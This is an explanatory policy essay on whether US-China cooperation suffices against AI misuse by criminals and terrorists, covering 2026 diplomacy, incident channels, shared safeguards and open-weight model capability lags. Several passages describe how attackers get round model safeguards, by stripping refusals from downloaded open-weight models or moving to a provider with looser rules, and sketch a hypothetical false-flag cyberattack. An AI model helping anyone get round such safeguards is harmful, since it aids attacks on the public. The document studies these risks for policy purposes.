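# Bilateral AI cooperation and international capacity-building against AI-enabled threats from non-state groups

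## The question, its terms and the main answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help criminals, terrorists and lone individuals do harm that once took more skill, money or people. Developers in the United States and China make most of the strongest AI models, so many proposals for reducing this danger start with an agreement between those two governments. But attackers and their victims live all over the world, often in countries whose police, regulators and technical agencies have few resources. Specialists therefore disagree about how much the two governments could achieve alone and how much depends on involving and helping other states.

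American and Chinese experts have discussed AI and national security since October 2019 in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The dialogue is "Track II", or unofficial, so participants do not negotiate for their governments. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. On January 29, 2026, Brookings published *AI risks from non-state actors*, four short essays by members of both delegations. In it, Chan, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026) considered whether, and under what conditions, the two countries could coordinate against AI misuse by non-state groups. They also considered whether this would be enough or whether the threat calls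 for broader cooperation and capacity-building.

In March, CISS then published a Chinese-language volume on the same subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which combines the two Chinese essays from the Brookings collection with four others. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold an official AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

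### Attackers and what AI adds

A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government. Kyle Chan, who opens the Brookings collection, applies the term to individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organizations and other malicious groups. Li Qiang, a contributor to Lu and colleagues, prefers the widest possible meaning, which includes companies, universities, non-governmental organizations and loose alliances of hackers. The wider meaning is useful because a company can leak a model or a laboratory can handle a pathogen carelessly, but it expands the subject to the regulation of nearly everyone who develops or uses AI. The narrower meaning fits the question better because the dispute is about people who intend harm.

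Even under the narrow meaning, some groups are hard to classify as state or non-state. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that AI companies have found both malicious actors and "state-associated groups" using AI in cyber operations. A gang that a government tolerates or pays does not fit clearly into either category, and that government has little reason to report on it to others.

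Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what an attacker could do without it. Chan defines "malicious uplift" as "the amplification of harmful capabilities for non-state actors". Uplift depends on what the attacker already knows and has. The same model may help a novice a great deal but a trained chemist hardly at all. A fair test compares the model with a search engine and a library, which the attacker would have anyway.

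Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, describes one such comparison in Lu and colleagues. OpenAI and outside academics tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, and found that without safeguards it helped non-specialists understand complicated chemical processes faster than ordinary searching did. It could not carry out or check a real synthesis, so its help was limited to knowledge and planning, and users would still have to do the laboratory work themselves. Later models raised more concern. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models do provide such help.

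Uplift can also mean greater speed and volume. Xiao gives the example of a small criminal network producing thousands of individually tailored attack messages in minutes. Qi Haotian of Peking University, in Chan and colleagues, adds that the danger depends on more than what a model contributes. It also comes from how hard attacks are to trace, the pairing of AI with sensitive fields such as biology, and weaknesses in older forms of governance such as cross-border law enforcement. For instance, an AI tool for designing biological material is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is poor and materials cross borders easily. If Qi is right, two governments could make every new model somewhat safer and much of the danger would remain, since part of it comes from institutions they do not run.

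### Two kinds of model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so the term does not refer to a fixed level of ability. Chan wrote at the start of 2026 that several hundred dollars would buy access to models performing at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. An agreement that covered only frontier models would leave out last year's models, some of which may already be good enough for fraud or simple intrusions.

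An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's servers, so the company can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and close an account. A person who has downloaded the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and the developer cannot recall it. Xiao points out that the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, which makes later investigation harder. She does not think closed models solve the problem, because people misuse those too and because closed models concentrate power in a few companies.

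The distinction matters particularly for any deal with China. At least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable open-weight systems, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A government can restrict the next release, but it cannot withdraw copies already downloaded around the world.

### Two, a few or many states

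Bilateral cooperation is between two states, here the United States and China unless another pair is named. Minilateral cooperation is among a small, chosen group, such as the network that several national AI safety institutes formed after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Multilateral cooperation is open to many or all states, usually through a treaty or a standing body such as the United Nations.

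One agreement can pass through all of these forms. In November 2024 the presidents of China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, proposes that the two countries now encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then take it to the United Nations. Sun also denies that their cooperation is meant to create a "G2", a pair of powers that would decide for everyone else. The denial addresses a real worry, because other states have reason to resist even sensible rules that they had no part in writing.

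### Two kinds of capacity-building

Security capacity-building helps a state prevent, detect, investigate and recover from attacks. It might train investigators to preserve digital evidence, equip a national team that responds to computer intrusions, or improve the supervision of laboratories. Development capacity-building gives a state computing power, skills and access so that it can itself use and shape AI.

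Participants in the debate often combine security and development. In Lu and colleagues, the lead contributor, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, proposes under a single heading a network to teach developing countries how to recognise AI misuse, a shared pool of safety technology, and support for digital infrastructure, models in local languages and control over national data. The network and the pool are plainly about security, while the rest is mostly about development. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, similarly links AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

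There are political reasons to combine measures against AI misuse with capacity-building. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government in a country where few people use AI has little to gain from a scheme that only restricts it. Qi argues that cooperation against misuse has to be compatible with development needs and can link security with development. Qi also warns that a narrow focus on restriction or containment could raise barriers for economies that are still catching up.

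The bundle is misleading, though, as a description of what makes people safer. A new data centre does not help a prosecutor obtain records from a server abroad, and a country that puts more of its hospitals and banks online without protecting them gives attackers more targets. Lu mentions a related fear among states and companies that capacity-building may itself lead to more misuse by non-state actors. That fear has some basis for the spread of powerful models but much less for the training of investigators, so it helps to specify which kind of assistance is meant. Some programmes do serve both purposes, since an engineer who learns to run AI systems can also learn to defend them.

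### What "enough" could mean

People who ask whether a deal between the United States and China is enough may have any of three standards in mind, and the answer can differ for each.

The most demanding is that the deal should remove most of the risk, wherever it falls. How much two countries could remove depends partly on how one measures risk. Xiao describes a broad international consensus that AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks, while chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are less likely but would have extreme consequences. If every incident counts equally, fraud and intrusion make up most of the total, and attackers do not always need a frontier model for those. If incidents are weighted by possible deaths, a few rare abilities matter most, and the two countries whose companies build the strongest models have much more influence over the outcome.

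A narrower standard is that the deal should protect the United States and China themselves, and their governments might settle for that. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), American participants in the dialogue define a catastrophic risk as an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of one nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An attack on a small country could meet that definition without injuring any American or Chinese citizens, which illustrates the gap between the narrower standard and the wider one. However, Qi expects that even small groups could use AI to cause disruption in weakly governed states, with effects on political stability across borders. How often such an attack would eventually harm the United States and China is an empirical question, and the answer is likely to differ between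 a contagious disease and a local fraud.

The most modest standard is that the deal be an adequate first step. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, applied a similar standard before the two presidents met in May 2026. They wanted talks to lay the groundwork for a common understanding of harms and countermeasures, without trying to negotiate specific outcomes. Even a limited agreement can meet this standard if it makes wider cooperation easier. The agreement fails if the two governments stop there, or if other states are deterred by what looks like a private arrangement.

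### How the four essayists answer

In the collection by Chan and colleagues, Chan writes that the two countries can agree on common safety guidelines, share information about attackers and open emergency channels. He gives the countries a central role but does not claim that their efforts would be enough.

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports these measures but doubts that they will be enough while the powers remain rivals. O'Hanlon thinks the measures are likely to work only if the major powers and institutions act with shared purpose, and ends the essay by urging China and Taiwan to find a workable political formula.

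Qi considers cooperation both necessary and achievable, and wants it to build capacity worldwide instead of shutting countries out of the technology.

Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese essayist, calls bilateral cooperation "necessary" but "far from sufficient". In Zheng's view, its value depends on whether it helps bring about a multilateral framework against the spread of dangerous AI.

None of the four argues that two countries could remove most of the risk by themselves, but they differ on what is missing. For O'Hanlon it is trust between the great powers, which adding many more signatories to an agreement would not create. Zheng worries about coverage because attackers can turn to whichever system has the loosest rules, so good relations between Washington and Beijing would not help much if a third country offered an easy alternative. Qi puts more weight on the ability of weaker states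 to enforce rules and respond to attacks, which neither trust nor a treaty provides. These diagnoses are compatible, but they imply different priorities for money and diplomatic effort.

All four essayists take part in a dialogue between the two countries, and people who do that for years tend to think cooperation is worthwhile. None of the essays contains anything like the much more hostile assessment from CNAS, which treats advanced Chinese AI as a serious threat to American national security.

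### The five stages of an attack

An attack with AI has roughly five stages, and different governments may control each of them.

| Stage | What happens | Governments best placed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a model | The attacker opens an account with an AI company or downloads an open-weight model | The developer's home state, and any state where a company hosts the model |
| Planning | The attacker uses the model to choose a target, fill gaps in knowledge and rehearse | The state where the attacker lives, and the AI company's home state if the company can see the account |
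| Getting materials or infrastructure | The attacker buys chemicals, genetic material or drones, or rents servers | The states where the suppliers do business |
| Striking | The attacker breaks into a network, releases an agent or launches a weapon | The state where the target is |
| Response | Defenders limit the damage, restore services and look for those responsible | The target's state, with help from states that hold evidence or suspects |

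Suppose a gang downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, runs it on rented servers in a second country and hacks a hospital in a third, while its members live in a fourth. China could have influenced the release of the model. The country with the servers can order them shut down, the gang's home state can make arrests, and the hospital's own government has to get the wards working again. The United States may have no direct control over any of this, unless a payment or a piece of software passes through an American company.

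Sun, in Lu and colleagues, writes that terrorist propaganda is similarly spread across countries. The model's supplier, the servers, the user and the audience are often in different ones, and each police force can act only within its own borders. A biological attack can also be stopped at another point, because the attacker needs physical material. O'Hanlon favours screening people who seek to use advanced tools for making genetic material. Screening can stop a buyer regardless of which AI model they used, but only in countries that require suppliers to do it.

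## What the United States and China can do together, and what they have agreed

Kyle Chan's three proposals in the Brookings collection address different stages of an attack. Common safeguards would apply before an attacker gets any help from a model, information sharing would help while the attacker is preparing, and an emergency line would be used once something has gone wrong. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they had announced no common safeguards or exchange of information about attackers.

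### Common safeguards on what models will do

Chan wants joint guidelines for releasing AI models, with limits on answers that could help someone carry out a cyber, chemical or biological attack. Each government would first have to supply a list of uses it considers too dangerous. It would also need some control over its own companies, which would train their models to refuse the listed requests, filter their outputs and test the refusals before release. Someone who failed to get help from an American model would then fail with a Chinese one too. Chan and colleagues call an attacker's choice of the system with the weakest safeguards "safety arbitrage". Chan's guidelines would prevent it only between these two countries.

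Such safeguards mainly stop people with little skill who use a model through a company's website. They do less against anyone who can download an open-weight model and strip out the refusals. They also suit some subjects better than others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, so refusing to answer hinders few legitimate users. But an engineer protecting a bank and a thief attacking it may both ask a model to find the flaws in a piece of software, and a rule strict enough to stop the thief would also stop the engineer. Qi Haotian suggests that the two countries begin with parallel limits on chemical and biological outputs, which avoids most of this difficulty.

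Michael O'Hanlon warns that computers and biological laboratories lack the conspicuous physical sites that make other weapons easier to control. Each country would therefore have serious difficulty checking whether the other was honoring an agreement on models that developers keep private. Publicly sold models are easier to check, because a foreign tester can open an account, send the agreed requests and count how many the model answers.

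Outsiders often cannot try the models that worry governments most. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander reported in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the American government was restricting Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, to approved users in the United States. Chinese officials would have had to rely on the American government's account of what the model refused to do.

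Secrecy is another problem, because a detailed list of forbidden requests and the tests that go with it would show a rival what a country's own weapons scientists consider feasible, and a leak would show attackers what to study. Vague guidelines avoid this but let each country interpret them as it likes. The two governments could also probably agree on definitions for nerve gas much sooner than for misinformation, which Chan includes among the dangers. Washington may not want more rules at all. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump expressed reluctance to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

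### Information about people who misuse models

Suppose an American AI company closes a user's account after the user asks a series of questions about producing a toxin. The user then opens an account with a Chinese company and continues from the same point. Today the Chinese company would see only a new customer asking a few odd questions.

Under Chan's second proposal, the American company would report the case to an agency in Washington, which would pass the pattern to a Chinese counterpart. The Chinese agency would then alert companies in China. If one of them recognised the new account, the police could look for its owner. Chan suggests that the two sides share the type of activity, examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, the likely purpose and the possible people or groups involved. The exchange would be most useful against attackers who divide their work among several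 services so that no single company sees enough to be alarmed.

The material is sensitive, however. Prompts and account records belong to private companies, and revealing how a company caught someone also shows others how to avoid being caught. Neither government will report hackers it employs or tolerates. The two also differ over whom they call a terrorist, so a list of names could help a state pursue its critics. Sharing technical patterns carries less of that risk. Neither side can tell what the other has held back, so an empty report might mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that somebody withheld the findings.

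Some evidence suggests that police cooperation can survive the rivalry. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official list of results from the September summit, reports that the two countries' agencies had recently solved several drug cases together and arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. Xi Jinping also said that joint work against telephone and online fraud had produced good results, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Fraud is the closer comparison, since criminals already use AI for it. However, both statements come from the Chinese government, which has an interest in showing that cooperation works. A log of intercepted prompts would also reveal much more about a country's intelligence methods than a shipment of drug ingredients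 does. Chan describes earlier cooperation of this kind as limited.

### An emergency line

For the line to work, each government needs an office that answers at any hour, with staff who can interpret technical evidence and enough authority to get quick answers from the country's own military, police and companies. The two governments also have to agree in advance what kind of event justifies a call. The office that receives an alert would acknowledge it, make inquiries at home and report back, and the two offices would stay in touch until they understood what had happened.

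A call seldom stops the first strike, but it can limit what follows, for example by giving the other country time to protect its hospitals from malicious software that is still spreading. It can also prevent retaliation against the wrong party. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, Xiao Qian worries about a related case in which one country's AI system malfunctions and the other mistakes the result for a deliberate attack.

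Officials who have never spoken to each other are unlikely to trust a sudden message in a crisis. Chan therefore wants regular exchanges over the line in quiet periods. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Qi and Xiao both recommend that the two sides work through hypothetical scenarios together, which would expose practical faults, such as a missing interpreter or an official without the authority to answer, when they would do little harm.

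### A false-flag attack, step by step

Chan's main example for the line is spoofing, in which a group disguises its attack to look as if it came from somewhere else. A group that wanted to turn the two powers against each other during a dispute over Taiwan could rent servers in Shanghai and download a Chinese open-weight model. To imitate a hacking unit that American analysts have linked to Beijing, it could have the model write intrusion code with comments in Chinese, and work only during Beijing office hours. It could then cut off the electricity in a Texas city.

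Within hours, American investigators trace the traffic to Shanghai and recognise the style of the code. Officials in Washington consider retaliating with a cyberattack. Before deciding, they use the line to send their Chinese counterparts the server addresses, the connection times and a sample of the code, and ask them to preserve the servers' records.

The Chinese officials now have to find out whether one of their own units was responsible and who rented the machines. The hosting company can provide payment details and the IP addresses the customer logged in from. The model's developer can't help, because the group ran a downloaded copy.

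Beijing replies that it was not responsible. This denial alone is almost no evidence of innocence, since a guilty government would send the same reply. A reply is evidence of innocence only to the extent that an innocent government is more likely to send it than a guilty one.

In a hypothetical case, American analysts begin 80% sure that China is responsible, which is odds of four to one. A denial without evidence does not change those odds. China then hands over server records that point to a customer in a third country. Suppose an innocent government could produce such records nine times in ten, while a guilty one could forge them convincingly three times in ten. The records then cut the odds by a factor of three, to four to three, which is still a 57% chance that China is responsible.

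Next, police in the third country raid an apartment and find the attackers' computer. Suppose the chance of such a find is 80% if China is innocent and 10% if it is guilty, and does not depend on the Chinese records. The odds that China is guilty then fall by another factor of eight, to one to six, which is a probability of about 14%.

In this example, the line gives the two governments time and starts the inquiry, but the evidence that changes the answer comes from a country that is not on the line. If the police there cannot trace the customer or do not know how to preserve a computer as evidence, Washington's estimate stays at 57% and it remains under pressure to act.

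The line could also fail earlier. American officials might not send the code because it would reveal how they detected the intrusion, and Chinese officials might regard server records as a state secret. For the first few hours, nobody may know that the attackers used AI, so officials might not think to use a line for AI incidents. The two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China's foreign ministry. Officials might report an attack on a power grid through that route instead, so staff at the two offices would need to know about each other.

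### From Geneva to Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the makeup of the delegations. They say the talks drifted towards politics and trade because the Americans sent mostly technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Zheng Lefeng, in the Brookings collection, points to the two sides' different views of the threat, their different approaches to policy and the coming change of government in Washington.

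That November in Lima, Xi and then US president Joe Biden made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva meeting with producing this statement, but Zheng sees no substantive outcome from Geneva. The order of events alone doesn't show which is right. MacCarthy and Schonander say neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's, so Lima was not a bargain. The diplomats negotiated when and how to announce a policy that each side already favoured.

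The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years, although the presidents called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. MacCarthy and Schonander identify the turning point as April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly.

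Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. China's foreign ministry said the two sides had a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue, but it gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Some reports said the presidents had signed a safety pact, but neither government's account supports this.

The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the planned talks a purpose when he spoke of a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models." He ranked the talks among the three most important achievements of the visit and expected them to start within four to eight weeks. Beijing did not confirm that timetable. As late as September 7, its foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, as 邵 and 冯 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*.

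### The September texts

The first exchange finally took place in New York that month, during a round of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as "candid, in-depth and constructive". On September 20, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans left chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

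Beijing accepted within a week. Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25, and both governments published the results shortly afterwards. The American version is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents its wording on AI alongside the Chinese wording.

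| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel | The same |

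The differences are small. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, so it probably does not limit the channel to especially powerful systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text still uses the ordinary term for AI. Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that they count the New York talks as the first.

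More important, neither text defines an incident, sets a date for opening the channel or obliges anyone to answer. In mid-November the public still had no information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent described prompt warnings from either side about serious incidents involving "its models". If that means only the sender's own models, the channel would suit an American company that discovers a dangerous leak, but it would work poorly in the Texas case, where the victim needs to ask about someone else's models.

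On September 28 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Without answering yes or no, spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed further exchanges with Washington but called for the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

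### Shenzhen and the missing round

On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in control. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year.

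The two governments gave different accounts of the meeting's results on AI. Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Bessent's wording varied between "any military decisions" and major military operations, which are very different commitments. The Chinese account includes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but no agreement on military use.

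Neither account mentions a dialogue round or a working incident channel. There is no known English-language report up to early December that the November round took place or that the channel had opened. Officials could still have held the round inside another meeting without announcing it, since the September exchange took place within trade talks. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an online discussion scheduled for November 23, was to cover how the countries were "moving forward" with both projects, which fits with work still in progress. On the public evidence, the two countries have agreed to create the channel, but nobody can use it yet. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

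### What became of the original aim

In May, Bessent presented the talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The AI passages of both September texts do not mention such actors and refer only to risks, benefits and incidents. By November 10, Bessent was speaking of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and after Shenzhen he emphasised an achievement concerning armed forces.

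The broader language could still cover the original aim. A terrorist's use of a model is plainly a risk and could count as an incident, and tests before release can measure whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. Officials may also have chosen general words to avoid arguing in public about which groups to name. Even so, no published commitment now requires either government to do anything specific about criminals or terrorists, and officials can easily use up the dialogue's limited hours on nuclear command and military drones. Those subjects matter greatly for avoiding war, but rules for militaries do not restrain criminal or terrorist groups.

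### How ambitious the talks should be

MacCarthy and Schonander argue for modest talks. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a short list of dangers: help with hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would adopt a safeguard because it sees the benefit for itself, not in exchange for concessions. They borrow this idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. They would leave aside chip exports, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open-weight models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its industry.

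Others want firmer commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with red lines, or limits that neither side may cross, on issues including cyber operations, biosecurity, stolen models and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that both plans ask too much of governments that do not yet trust each other. They say red lines might come later, once the two sides have built confidence.

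Views do not divide neatly by country. Xiao's position is close to MacCarthy and Schonander's. She calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and favours narrow exchanges on testing, terminology and incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao considers red lines essential, at least for nuclear command, and Zheng wants the two countries to develop them for AI more generally. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incident reporting and model testing but insists on reciprocity. Cai thinks China would not accept a subordinate place in a risk-assessment system that the United States designed alone.

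Self-interest was enough to produce a safeguard in Lima, because a government that let a machine launch its nuclear weapons would endanger itself first. It is less likely to produce good safeguards against criminal misuse. A company may gain customers by weakening its model's safeguards, while the victims of the resulting crimes may live in Brazil or Kenya. The company's home government then has less reason to act, and an exchange of best practices gives it no new reason. This gap in MacCarthy and Schonander's approach is widest for ordinary fraud and hacking. Governments have a much stronger interest in preventing misuse that could spread a contagious disease, which could reach Beijing or Washington within weeks.

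Still, the events of 2026 mostly support MacCarthy and Schonander's caution about what was possible. The two governments needed four months to arrange a first conversation, and then agreed on a dialogue and a channel but published no red lines. The channel is a partial version of Triolo's crisis mechanism, although MacCarthy and Schonander had also allowed for a promise to get in touch between meetings about urgent developments.

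They also seem right that safety talks can continue alongside the contest over chips, and McGuire agrees. The presidents met in Shenzhen even though the American Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days earlier. But the rivalry affects how officials define the problem. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. If he is right about the attacks, the United States also has a direct interest in better safeguards on Chinese models, which an American lead does not provide.

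The two governments could agree to more than an exchange of advice without signing a treaty with red lines. They could promise to acknowledge an alert within an hour, preserve server records when the other asks, and name an office that will answer questions about an attack regardless of who made the model. Each side would soon notice if the other broke such a promise, and neither would have to open its laboratories to inspection. These small commitments also fit Qi's advice to build trust through limited, separate steps. A joint exercise based on something like the Texas power cut would be an easy way to test whether the two governments could keep them.

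## How much of the supply of dangerous AI two countries control

An agreement between the United States and China on strict common safeguards for every AI model their companies sell would go well beyond a dialogue and an incident channel. Its value would depend on how much of the world's dangerous AI comes from those companies and how long attackers would have to wait for an alternative.

### The case that two countries are enough

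Few countries have the enormous computing power needed to train a frontier model. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The panel also finds that companies in these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Onmanorama (2026) reports the panel's count of notable models produced in 2025 as 59 from American institutions, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world, which gives the two countries 88% of the total.

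Rules for AI developers also protect people everywhere. If an American company trains its model to refuse help with a pathogen, that protects people in Lagos as much as people in Chicago, without any action by the Nigerian government. Two governments can also reach a deal faster than 193 can. The most destructive abilities tend to appear first in frontier models, so a deal between the countries that build them would let those countries address each new danger early. None of the four Brookings essays makes a claim this strong, but the argument is serious, and if it were right, governments would save a great deal of money and diplomatic effort.

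The figures behind it are slightly uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, gives the same 75%, so the panel may be repeating an older estimate. Any list of known machines also omits secret ones. Still, these errors would have to be very large to change the overall conclusion.

A bigger problem is that a country can host an industry without controlling it. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but it expressly rules out compulsory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The scheme reportedly does not cover open-source models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and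 closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers specific to advanced models. Both governments would probably need new domestic rules before they could keep a strict promise to each other.

Market share is also a poor measure of protection. A cartel with 88% of a market can raise prices for most customers, but an attacker needs only one good enough model and can get it from the other 12%.

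### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the largest gap in any deal about what companies sell. Researchers usually measure how far these models trail the closed frontier in units of time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes calculating this lag by finding the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high as the open model, then subtracting that date from the open model's release date.

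GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the general index in this analysis, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. By June, however, the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures only how far GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.4, so it does not predict when an open model will reach 60.

For hacking, the most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It put the lag between leading open-weight models and the best closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models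 from four months earlier. AISI also ran models ten times each through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests that month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of an American model from February and its overall ability as similar to that of one from December 2025, which implies lags of four and six months. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a longer gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

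A newer comparison from December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about four months after Anthropic's model, and published its weights in November, about five months after. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the same model was only 93 days behind on general scores on December 3.

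| Measurement | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 4 to 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

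*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may overstate how capable open models are. AISI, however, made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A lag of three to seven months is a fair reading of the 2026 figures, though the lower end seems too short for hacking.

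The case of Mythos 5 shows how briefly a government can restrict access to a given level of AI capability. In July, the American government allowed only approved users in the United States to work with the model. By November, anyone in the world could download a model that performed comparably in AISI's tests.

### Other ways round a deal

The deal would not bind developers in third countries. Mistral, a French company, is known for its open-weight models, and the panel's count includes 13 notable models from outside the United States and China. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model with minimal evaluation even if another would consider it too dangerous to release. They found no common standard for such decisions in the United States, China, the European Union or Britain.

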